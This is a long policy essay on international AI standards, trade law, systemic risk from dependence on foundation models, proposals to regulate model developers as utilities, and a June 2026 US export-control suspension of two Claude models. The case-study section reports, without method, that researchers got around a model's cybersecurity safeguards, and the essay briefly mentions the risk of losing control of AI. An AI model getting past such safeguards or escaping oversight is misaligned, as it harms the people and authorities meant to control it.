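# International AI standards and the case for agreeing to limit dependence on foundation models that pose systemic risk

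## How AI standards are made and what systemic risk means

International AI standards are documents that set common definitions, tests or requirements for artificial intelligence. Specialist organisations write them, mainly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Companies and governments can choose whether to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

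Hospitals, banks and ministries in many countries now run software on a handful of large AI models. *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026) notes that the United States and China are the dominant developers, and neither is adopting comprehensive regulation of the European kind. States also disagree about what their police and security services may do with AI, and technical committees will not settle that. One argument in AI governance is that the same states could still agree on a larger role for standards, using them to limit dependence on models whose failure or withdrawal would hurt them all.

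### One model under many products

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others use to build products. Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, traces this reuse to transfer learning, in which what a model learns from one task carries over to others. A company that wants software to summarise contracts can therefore give instructions to a general model, or train it a little further on contracts (fine-tuning), instead of training its own model from scratch. When Meltzer wrote, only large companies had the computing capacity, data and staff to train a foundation model from scratch. Others often used one through an application programming interface (API), which let their software send requests to a model on another company's computers.

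Suppose a small firm sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge letters. When a doctor presses a button, the tool collects the patient's notes, adds a page of the firm's instructions, and sends everything to a model company's data centre, perhaps in another country. A few seconds later a draft comes back and the doctor corrects it. The firm wrote the instructions and built the interface and the link to the hospital's records, but it rents the model that writes the draft. The hospital has no contract with the model company and may not know which model it is using.

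A single model can serve an insurer's claims desk and a city's tax office at the same time, so thousands of unrelated products can depend on it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that customers can run copies on their own machines. Nobody can switch those copies off remotely, but customers must provide the machines and staff.

### How ISO and IEC agree on a standard

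The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one for each country. Each decides which technical committees to join and whether to participate or observe. According to ISO, participating members vote on a committee's drafts, while observing members follow the work and comment. ISO/IEC (2026) sets out the detailed procedure and is the first edition of the Directives to give both organisations a single set of rules.

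A standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body or a committee. The participating members have twelve weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts to the work. A working group then writes a draft. National bodies nominate its members, but ISO has them serve as independent experts, not delegates. The draft goes to the committee for at least eight weeks of comments, and the committee must answer every comment. New drafts follow until the chair judges that the members have reached consensus.

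Consensus is defined here as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take every view into account. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but under the Directives it is not a veto, even if they fail.

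The draft then goes to every national body for a formal twelve-week ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If the committee then makes technical changes, a final draft normally goes to a six-week ballot with the same two thresholds.

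Suppose 30 participating members and 20 other national bodies vote on a draft. It passes if at least 20 of the 30 participating members vote for it and no more than 12 of all 50 voters vote against it. The United States and China have one vote each, which is far too few to block the draft even together.

However, those who send experts to the working group shape the text long before a ballot. *Trading with intelligence*, a report by the World Trade Organization's secretariat, points out that developing countries often lack the resources and expertise to follow many standards projects at once. These countries can therefore have an equal vote on a standard they did not help write.

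The process is also slow. The four rounds of voting and comment take 38 weeks at their default lengths, not counting drafting. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though they can extend the deadline once by up to a year. A project that entered the work programme in November 2023, when Meltzer was using GPT-4 as the leading example of a foundation model, would reach the 36-month limit in November 2026. One quicker option is a Publicly Available Specification, a document for urgent market needs, which requires only a simple majority of the participating members voting. It lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into a more permanent document.

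Terminology and definitions are the easiest things for such a procedure to agree on, and some international AI standards of that kind already exist. Ethical values are harder, and the WTO secretariat reports a dispute about them. Some scholars think it implausible, or even improper, for an international committee to fix values that differ between societies. Others answer that a standard can state widely shared principles and leave the detail open. This dispute is a large part of why dependence looks like a promising subject for standards. A required notice period before a model's withdrawal, or a test of whether a hospital can work without the model, involves less moral disagreement than a rule on surveillance. It may involve plenty of commercial disagreement, which is not obviously a smaller obstacle.

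### How a voluntary document gains force

ISO and IEC cannot compel anyone to follow their standards, because their members are standards bodies, not legislatures. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, makes the usual distinction between technical regulations, which are mandatory measures that governments impose, and standards, which are voluntary.

A voluntary standard can gain force through law. A legislature may copy its requirements into a statute, or accept compliance with the standard as evidence of compliance with the statute. A standard can also gain force through procurement, when a buyer writes it into a contract. For example, a health ministry could refuse to buy any letter-drafting tool unless its maker has shown in a published test that wards can keep discharging patients while the model is down. Parliament would not need to vote on this requirement,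 and a firm that wants the ministry's business will comply.

Trade rules work less directly, by pushing governments that do regulate towards international standards. The main rule is Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement). It requires a member that regulates to use relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete as a basis for its regulation, unless they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve its legitimate objective.

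A regulation that follows the international standard and serves one of the objectives that the agreement names, such as national security or the protection of health, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another member can still try to prove otherwise. If the regulation departs from the standard, or no international standard exists, and it may significantly affect trade, the member must announce it while it is still a draft, notify the others through the WTO secretariat, supply copies on request and take written comments into account. In an emergency, a government may act first and notify afterwards.

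The WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade would give a standard on dependence only limited support. It does not oblige states to regulate. Its presumption that rules following international standards do not create unnecessary obstacles to trade covers only rules that serve the objectives the agreement names, and continuity of service is not one of them. A rule for hospitals could rest on health and a rule for power grids on national security, but a rule for ordinary office software would be harder to justify under a named objective. Article 1.4 also excludes government purchasing specifications, which fall under a separate agreement on procurement. A health ministry would therefore not have to meet the agreement's requirements when it sets purchasing specifications, but it would also not be subject to Article 2.4, which generally requires states to base technical regulations on international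 standards.

A more basic doubt is whether the TBT Agreement, which applies to products, covers a rented model at all. The WTO secretariat describes developing and implementing AI as, at its core, a computer service, and services come under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. That treaty's main guarantees of market access and equal treatment apply only in sectors that a member has listed. Of 141 schedules of commitments, 84 include computer services and only 53 cover the whole sector.

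Governments have not waited for an answer. The EU's draft AI Act went to the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Committee in 2021 and later came up there as a trade concern. Azevedo (2025), in *From transparency to standards*, calls the committee a unique forum for reviewing national AI rules in advance. Meltzer proposed removing some of the doubt by including a TBT-style duty to use international AI standards in new trade agreements.

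### Two senses of systemic risk

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) discusses the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off a cascade, and quotes Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition of systemic risk as "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The damage spreads through the connections between banks, so this can happen even if no single bank is remarkable.

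In AI policy, "systemic risk" has acquired a second meaning, and official texts often use the term for both. The EU's AI Act, for instance, ties systemic risk to the most capable models but also refers to effects that spread along the value chain. Separate names help distinguish the two dangers. Systemic risk from capability is the risk that a model is powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or because people lose control of it. Systemic risk from dependence is the risk that many users fail together because they rely on the same model or supplier.

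A model can pose either risk without the other. For example, a laboratory might have just finished a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and given twenty of its staff access. The harm could be enormous if someone stole the model, but deleting it would not disrupt any hospital or bank. A small, five-year-old model that turns doctors' speech into text in most of a country's hospitals could not plan a cyberattack. But if it stopped working or began to mistranscribe the names of drugs, all those hospitals would have the same problem at once.

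Hacker and colleagues similarly object to any test based on the computation used in training, because it can miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure and include large ones that few people use. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Counting users is a better test, but it does not measure dependence either, since people can quickly stop using a popular website. Users depend on a system when they cannot replace it quickly or cheaply, which may be true of a system with only a few hundred institutional customers.

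The risks from a model's capabilities and from dependence on it tend to occur together, since the most capable models attract the most customers. This makes it more important to distinguish them, because the remedy for one can worsen the other. The obvious response to a model that proves dangerously capable is to withdraw it, but a sudden withdrawal harms the people who depend on it. The argument for agreement among states mainly concerns dependence, and it does not require them to share a view of how dangerous frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) are.

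### Three forms of dependence

The hospital's discharge-letter tool can stop being useful for quite different reasons, and a precaution against one may give no protection against another.

Dependence is technical when the danger is that the model itself fails, either because the data centre goes offline or because the model keeps answering but is wrong. Wrong answers are easier to overlook than an outage. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model whose biased outputs spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Tests and a manual fallback help. A second model also helps if it does not make the same mistakes, but it may do so if the developers trained both models on similar data.

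Commercial dependence can cause problems even when the model works, because the supplier can change the terms. It may raise the price, forbid medical uses or retire the version on which a firm tested its hospital tool. The firm must then pay more or retest the tool on a new version while the hospital waits. Contracts can deal with much of this through notice periods and guaranteed support, but a small firm has little power to negotiate such terms. This is one reason to want a common standard that every customer can cite.

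Political dependence means that a government can cut off access, for example by ordering a company to stop serving customers abroad. A contract gives little protection because the supplier must obey the order, and a second supplier in the same country adds little. The TBT Agreement limits the technical rules that a state may impose on imports, but it does not oblige any state to keep its companies exporting. Its preamble also recognises that no country should be prevented from protecting its essential security interests. A standard could still require the hospital to keep a replacement ready, perhaps a model with published weights on its own machines. A promise of continued access would have to come from the supplier state's government, because national standards bodies cannot make that commitment by voting.

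## A proposal to treat foundation models as utilities

Governments have long regulated electricity, water and telephone companies as utilities, which owe the public special duties because so many people rely on them and cannot easily leave. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, argued that governments should treat foundation model companies the same way in a January 2026 episode of the podcast *Ethical Machines*. The host, Blackman (2026), summarises Bryson's argument in *We Need International Agreement on AI Standards*: companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are utility providers, and the only safe way forward is a "transnational coalition of the willing" that creates and enforces ethical and safety standards.

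### A treaty that states could join and leave

Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, describes the institution in more detail and compares the present with the late nineteenth century, when private wealth and power outgrew governments' means of regulating them. Bryson argues that electricity, railways and telephones could also have become transnational businesses, but states kept them national because they saw them as essential to national security. Today's digital companies were not restrained in this way. National antitrust law more or less kept up until about 1980, then fell behind.

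Bryson proposes a transnational, but not global, treaty organisation that governments could join and leave quickly. Through taxes, each member would receive a share of the regulated companies' revenue in proportion to the data, customers and infrastructure in its territory. States that helped pay for regulation would receive more. Members would also boycott or penalise companies that broke the agreed guidelines. In return, companies would get stable costs, laws and access, and a part in negotiating the rules.

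No single state could veto a decision. Bryson suggests that decisions should need the support of governments representing about 70% of the population covered, whereas ISO gives each national body one vote. If every country joined, the United States and China, with about a fifth of the world's people, could not block a decision together, but China and India, with more than a third, could. To address this, Bryson tentatively suggests letting the constituent states of very populous countries vote independently, but the Chinese government seems unlikely to accept a separate vote for a province such as Sichuan.

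The main weakness of this design as a protection against dependence is that members can leave easily. A hospital most needs a promise of continued access when relations between its government and the supplier state turn bad, which is also when the supplier state would leave. Bryson expects the shared revenue to keep members in. That may persuade a buyer state to stay, but a supplier state already taxes these companies at home and has much less to lose by leaving. Bryson calls the plan ambitious and asks readers for legal and diplomatic precedents, so it is fair to treat it as a sketch.

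The proposal gives the United Nations a limited role. *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* (Bryson, 2026) asks for rules that work together without being identical, and for UN help in negotiating treaties among states. In shorter notes from the same month, Bryson writes that the UN "should never attempt to become a weaponisable centralised enforcer", because concentrated power is easier for industry to capture. Diplomats seem to have reached a similar position independently. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the 2026 Geneva dialogue proposed connecting existing initiatives without creating a supranational regulator.

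The April texts also complicate the utility argument. Bryson wants many providers, "for both innovation and resilience", and thinks only a very few digital services naturally grow to a scale that makes this difficult. The examples are web search, advertising technology, operating systems, logistics, cloud services and political communication, but not foundation models. If several companies can supply good models side by side, the usual economic reason for utility regulation is weaker, and the case has to rest on how badly customers would suffer if they lost the service.

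### What a utility would owe its customers

Bryson's post of May 2026 gives little detail about the duties, but ordinary utility law gives a good idea of them. The most important duty for a hospital is continuity of service. Section 214 of the US Communications Act, for instance, requires a telephone carrier to get the federal regulator's approval before it discontinues service to a community. A similar rule for models would stop a developer from retiring the version behind the discharge-letter tool until the hospital had time to test another. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, just as a gas company may shut off a leaking pipe. Somebody would have to decide which models qualify for the exception, and a developer, a regulator and a foreign hospital may well disagree.

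Utilities must usually provide equal access too, giving comparable customers comparable service on comparable terms. Under this rule, a model company that also sold hospital software could not charge a small rival in that market more for the same model or give it slower answers.

Inspection is the duty Bryson has discussed longest and most specifically. In the Big Tech podcast's *Joanna J. Bryson on Regulating the Software behind Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Bryson rejects the idea that neural networks are too obscure to regulate. An inspector does not have to understand the weights, any more than a court has to examine a defendant's synapses. The useful questions are how the developer built and tested the system, which data went into it, what it was for and who monitors it. People do all of these things and can record them. When a car's brakes fail, the maker's records help to show who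 was at fault, and the maker may have to recall the car and pay for the damage.

Liability is awkward in a long supply chain. If the model starts to get drug doses wrong, the small firm that sold the hospital its tool may have to pay for a fault it could neither see nor repair. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) reasonably argues that firms in this position would benefit from regulation of the developers above them, partly because it would let the firms share liability with them.

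Regulators often control a utility's prices as well, and some versions of the idea call for public ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes splitting each company in two. Public managers would run the research side like the national laboratories. The computing side would become something like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules to balance prices against the need to raise capital. Americans might benefit, but a hospital in Nairobi would be neither a ratepayer nor a voter. Its supplier would belong to a foreign public authority, which would, if anything, increase its political dependence.

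*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) describes a version that would be easier to apply in other countries. Small local data centres, comparable to electricity substations, would give schools and hospitals stable access and reduce their reliance on distant cloud companies. These centres would protect against a foreign cut-off only if nobody abroad could switch off the models running in them.

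### Regulating dependence or reducing it

Utility regulation and a diversity of providers are different responses to dependence on a supplier, and they can interfere with each other. A regulator of electricity networks typically accepts that one company will own the wires in a town, because a second set would be wasteful, and limits what that company may do. Customers remain as dependent as before, but their supplier now has duties. With several interchangeable suppliers, customers would depend less on any one and need fewer of those duties.

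The right treatment for foundation models depends partly on how many developers the market can support. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find high concentration in parts of the AI supply chain and cite earlier work by one of them on the natural monopoly characteristics of machine learning. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* gives the fixed cost of training as a reason to expect concentration in the market for the most advanced models. A developer pays that cost once, however many customers it has, so the largest developer can have the lowest training cost per customer.

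There is evidence on the other side. The Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* reports that the costs of AI applications have fallen by as much as 90% in recent years, and that open-source ecosystems have put powerful tools within reach of smaller actors. A hospital that wants a model to write discharge letters may not need the most advanced one. The European Policy Centre's *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech* takes a middle position, arguing that even a competitive market will have only a limited number of foundation model providers, so competition policy has to come with special responsibilities for the dominant ones. This view seems about right for frontier models, but too pessimistic for the models that many institutions buy for routine work.

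Badly chosen duties would make the market more concentrated. A requirement to keep every model running for five years costs little per customer for a company with 100,000 customers, but it might put an entrant with twenty out of business. It also gives the hospital less reason to pay for a backup, since the law appears to have dealt with the problem.

The US Federal Communications Commission mainly managed telephone monopolies before the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and promoted competition afterwards, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*. Even then, it had to judge, among other things, whether the fees companies charged to connect to one another's networks were just and reasonable. A government that wants many model providers should likewise expect to need a regulator.

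Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, suggests combining the two treatments. It would apply utility-style rules to cloud infrastructure, so that everyone gets fair access to computing, alongside competition rules and publicly funded AI that can compete with private models. For the models themselves, the safest duties are probably those that help a customer leave, such as a long notice period or a right to take test results and stored instructions elsewhere. These duties protect a customer such as a hospital while it depends on a supplier, and also make it less dependent. Price controls and protected territories don't do both.

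### The general case for common rules, and its critics

One reason for states to set standards together is that harm from AI crosses borders. The hospital's model may run in another country, where the hospital's own government cannot send inspectors. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes international coordination as necessary for this reason. But coordination is slow. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) see a promising foundation for international regimes but also list serious obstacles, including competition between states over AI and dysfunctional international institutions. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, conclude that governments are acting too slowly on binding law and look to non-binding instruments in the meantime. Slowness is a strong objection to rules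 about what a model can do, because models change before the rules arrive, but it is a weaker objection to rules that limit dependence. A requirement to give a year's notice, or to show that wards can work without the model, does not mention any particular model and so goes out of date slowly.

Divergent rules also hinder trade. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) reports that more than 80 countries had advanced AI strategies or legislation by mid-2026, and African states suffer disproportionately when these frameworks are incompatible. A firm that sells its letter-drafting tool in ten countries may have to pass ten different tests. Large companies also object to divergent rules. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and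 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States.

Their enthusiasm is a reason for suspicion, since a single set of rules gives industry a single process to capture. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) warns that a process limited to technical issues would solve the companies' problem and let governments merely appear active. It recommends accepting the offer, but including governments and civil society and making the standards enforceable. The standards would cover connections for application developers, access to computing power and audits of company conduct, duties similar to those that regulators impose on utilities. Bryson would instead keep the regulators separate, because divergence can be useful. The two approaches can be partly combined. National banking regulators enforce the common capital requirements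 known as Basel III, and a common test for model dependence could work similarly, so that a company that persuaded one regulator to be lenient would still face the others.

A third argument is that states undercut one another. If one country imposes expensive duties, companies may prefer its neighbour, so every government hesitates to go first. A common rule removes the temptation, but the states most inclined to undercut will join only if the rule is weak. Hoxtell (2025), the GPPi study's lead author, finds a similar weakness in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Its exemptions cover most private-sector activity, which will probably limit its effect and makes it not much use against dependence on private companies.

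However, rules on dependence need less protection from undercutting by other countries than most rules do, because many of them apply to the buyer. A hospital cannot move abroad to avoid keeping a backup, so if its ministry requires one, its patients are safer even if the neighbouring country requires nothing.

The most important argument for small states is that acting together gives them bargaining power. In the 2020 interview, Bryson uses the EU's data protection law as the model. Member states keep their own laws and police but harmonise enough to set a joint condition for doing business with any of them. Technology companies fought the law hard, then complied and found it convenient to have one set of rules for 28 countries. Bryson has also heard that the African Union has some success threatening a collective boycott when a company disrespects one member's laws, though its members find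 harmonisation difficult. The African Union example is hearsay, and the EU is an unusually rich market, providing by Bryson's estimate at least a fifth of the American technology giants' revenue.

Pooling markets does not give governments expertise. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* points out that governments without their own experts cannot negotiate confidently with frontier-model providers. A government also cannot credibly threaten to boycott a model that its hospitals cannot do without. A coalition of dependent states would therefore have to arrange replacements before making any threats. The need for replacements was probably clear to customers who lost access to two Claude models in June 2026.

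### Why states might agree on dependence and not on policing

None of this explains why states would agree more easily on dependence than on other subjects. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes three approaches to the digital order: a market-driven American one, a rights-driven European one and a state-driven Chinese one with extensive censorship and surveillance. States that differ this much will not agree on what police may do with AI, but they might still agree on dependence, for the following reason.

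1. Many states rely on foundation models that they cannot replace quickly, and would suffer from a failure or withdrawal whatever their form of government.
2. Rules on notice, backups and replacement would reduce that harm, and they work better or cost less when several states adopt the same ones.
3. A state can adopt such rules without changing what its police may do.
4. Rules on police use would require some states to give up powers that they value more than secure access to models.
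5. A state joins an agreement only if it expects to be better off with it than without it.
6. Therefore some states will reject a package of both kinds of rule and accept the dependence rule alone.

In this example, states A and B buy their models from companies based in state C. The numbers are invented, with positive numbers for gains from a rule and negative numbers for losses.

| State | Dependence rule | Policing rule | Both as a package |
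|---|---|---|---|
| A (buyer) | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| B (buyer) | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| C (supplier) | −4 | 0 | −4 |

If diplomats offer the rules as a package, only A accepts, so there is no treaty. If they offer the rules separately, A and B both accept the dependence rule and gain 3 each, but B still refuses the policing rule. C refuses the dependence rule either way, because its companies would lose business and its government would lose leverage.

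Whether A and B can gain their 3 points each without C depends on the rule. They can require their own hospitals to keep backups, and they can refuse to buy from companies that give no notice, but they cannot prevent C's government from ordering a cut-off. Only C can promise not to do that, and it would want something in return. In the example, a deal is possible because the buyers gain 6 points in total and C loses 4. If points can be transferred like money, A and B could each pay C 2.25 and all three states would come out ahead. No payment could make all three better off under the package, because its gains and losses add up to −1.

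The result depends on how much B dislikes the policing rule. If B lost 2 points from the rule instead of 5, B would accept the package with a net gain of 1, and A would get 5 points instead of 3. A government that cares about police surveillance would then be foolish to separate the rules, because access to a dependence agreement is the best thing it can offer B in exchange. Human rights advocates therefore have a good reason to resist separation unless they believe premise 4. That premise is a plausible empirical claim, but it isn't obviously true of every state with an intrusive police force.

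Bryson's treaty departs from this logic by combining duties for utilities with revenue sharing and favouring governments that support the rule of law. B might well reject that combination, or accept it only on the poorer terms that Bryson would give to less compliant members. The argument for separating dependence from policing can succeed even if her treaty never exists.

Its most doubtful premise is the third, that rules on dependence do not affect policing. Judit Bayer, who teaches media and international law at the Budapest Business School, notes in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025) that leading developers prohibit military, surveillance or disinformation uses in their contracts. A utility's duty of equal access would either override those prohibitions or require a list of customers whom a developer may turn away. Negotiators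 would fight first over whether to list police forces, and facial recognition suggests how hard it is to keep such disputes out of technical work. An international rule therefore has a better chance if it covers continuity and replacement and leaves equal access to each state.

### An agreement without contested values

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) also proposes a stripped-down agreement, though about a different danger. Bayer observes that states disagree about liberalism and about how far to favour corporations over the public. Bayer therefore argues that negotiators should leave out human rights, labour and other divisive issues, and begin with the one outcome that no state wants, an advanced AI that escapes control and threatens civilisation. Bayer compares this to an alien invasion, which might persuade governments to set their feuds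 aside. A new organisation would watch for signs of such systems, set basic safety requirements and respond to crises. It could take on more contentious subjects later.

The method resembles the case for separating dependence from policing, but the resulting agreement would not cover dependence. Bayer's longer paper excludes market regulation from the mandate, along with privacy and bias, because global agreement on these subjects is still hard to reach. A requirement that a supplier give a hospital a year's notice would surely count as market regulation, so it would fall outside the mandate.

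Bayer argues that silence about values helps, citing the success of bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose members write technical standards without debating constitutional principles. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because IEEE standards are voluntary. Bayer also compares institutions and finds that fast and adaptable bodies tend to lack coercive powers, while those with such powers often become politicised. Perhaps the engineers get along because states can ignore their standards with few consequences. A standard on dependence might seem less neutral once a ministry used it to exclude a supplier.

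Catastrophe is also more controversial than Bayer hopes. In answers to the UN, Bryson asks for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". States do agree on language about values in some settings. The UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI and human rights without a vote on 6 October 2026, as the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* reports. Council resolutions do not bind states, which probably made agreement easier.

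Bayer would create an artificial bottleneck for enforcement. Developers would register the APIs through which customers reach high-risk models, and the organisation could revoke the access keys of those who broke its principles. Bayer acknowledges that some users would get around this with unregistered or private connections. A worse problem for the hospital is that a central registry would be one more thing that could cut off its model, and an error or a political dispute there could affect every registered model at once. The registry is close to the weaponisable enforcer that Bryson fears. Bayer would also give states a veto over the founding standards, whereas Bryson wants no veto players.

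The two dangers also require agreements with different members. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if frontier AI carries risks on the scale its developers describe, governance cannot be limited to a coalition of democracies. One state outside the agreement could build the dangerous system. An agreement to limit dependence needs fewer members, because a dozen buyer states can make themselves safer even if everyone else stays out.

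### Whether a few developers are easier to oversee

Anyone who wants more providers has to consider that governments may find a few large companies easier to supervise, because inspectors can get to know five laboratories but not five hundred. The British Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, urges the government to deliver them.

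This argument is good when the systemic risk comes from capability. It is much weaker when the risk comes from dependence, because the companies are easy to find but hard to discipline. If one developer's model runs in 90 of a country's 100 hospitals, a regulator who threatens to suspend it also threatens those hospitals. If five developers serve 18 hospitals each, a suspension affects only 18, and the other four developers may be able to serve those hospitals instead. A company might then believe the regulator's threat.

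Having only a handful of American companies to supervise may be convenient for Washington, but it does little for a government with no frontier developer within its borders. The Oxford Law Blogs post argues that such governments have more power over deployers, the firms that use models in their products, than over developers. Deployers operate locally, so a state can punish them without help from abroad. They are also numerous, so they are not a small group with a shared interest in lenient enforcement, and those that obey the law want their competitors to obey it too.

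The two aims still conflict. Publishing a model's weights protects a hospital if the developer withdraws the model, but it also makes the model impossible to recall if it turns out to be dangerous. For drafting letters, though, a hospital needs only two or three adequate models, preferably from different countries, and these may not have to be frontier models. Governments can use their own purchases to encourage a market that offers this choice, since public procurement is roughly 13% of GDP in OECD countries, according to the Irish Examiner. A health ministry could start by requiring every supplier of hospital software to show that its product also works with a second developer's model.

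## The suspension of two Claude models in June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both off for all customers the same day. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, on 30 June. The episode is the clearest case so far of political dependence on a frontier model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model.

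### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

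The letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who work for Anthropic. It did not forbid Americans to use the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A business customer may have hundreds of employees using a single API connection, and nothing in their requests shows their nationality. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

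The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that government testers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these claims. But Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading (*The Anthropic episode*).

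The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

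Before Fable returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Fable passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Any firm that had tested its product on the original version had a reason to retest it.

### How an "is informed" letter works

Most export controls are published rules. A company looks up its product on a list, checks where the product is going and who will use it, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. With an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department instead tells one company privately that certain exports now need a licence. The company can apply for one, so the letter is not formally a ban, but exporting is illegal until the licence is granted. In its letter to Anthropic, the department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as Dawn's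 *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. A competitor can keep selling a similar product unless it gets a letter too.

Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it, so the letter could apply to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

The legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Using the second ground to require a licence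 for every foreigner in the world had no precedent. Treating remote use of a model as an export was also new. The department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

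A court might have agreed with these objections, but customers could not have waited for a ruling, because the order took effect in an evening and a lawsuit can take months. The department also did not need to consult widely first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

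### The US government's case

The best argument for this power is that dangerous capabilities can spread faster than ordinary rules can stop them. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If someone gets around the safeguards on such a model, each day of access could give attackers information that a later order could not take back. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China or Russia might get help from the models. When a member of Congress asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler replied that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

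In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but asked for a transparent process set out in statute. Christakis adds that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act on a credible warning of this kind.

Christakis also argues convincingly that officials adopted the rule about nationality because they wanted the models offline and export controls were the only quick way to do it. No US law clearly allows the government to switch off a model for Americans at short notice, whereas export controls were already available and apply to foreigners by design. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone.

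This is a good case for some emergency power, but a weaker one for the power that Lutnick used. Nationality is a poor indicator of whether a person is dangerous, and the order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital's network but not an American criminal. Kessler also told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. A power that officials defend as an emergency measure is more worrying when they also use it as a bargaining threat.

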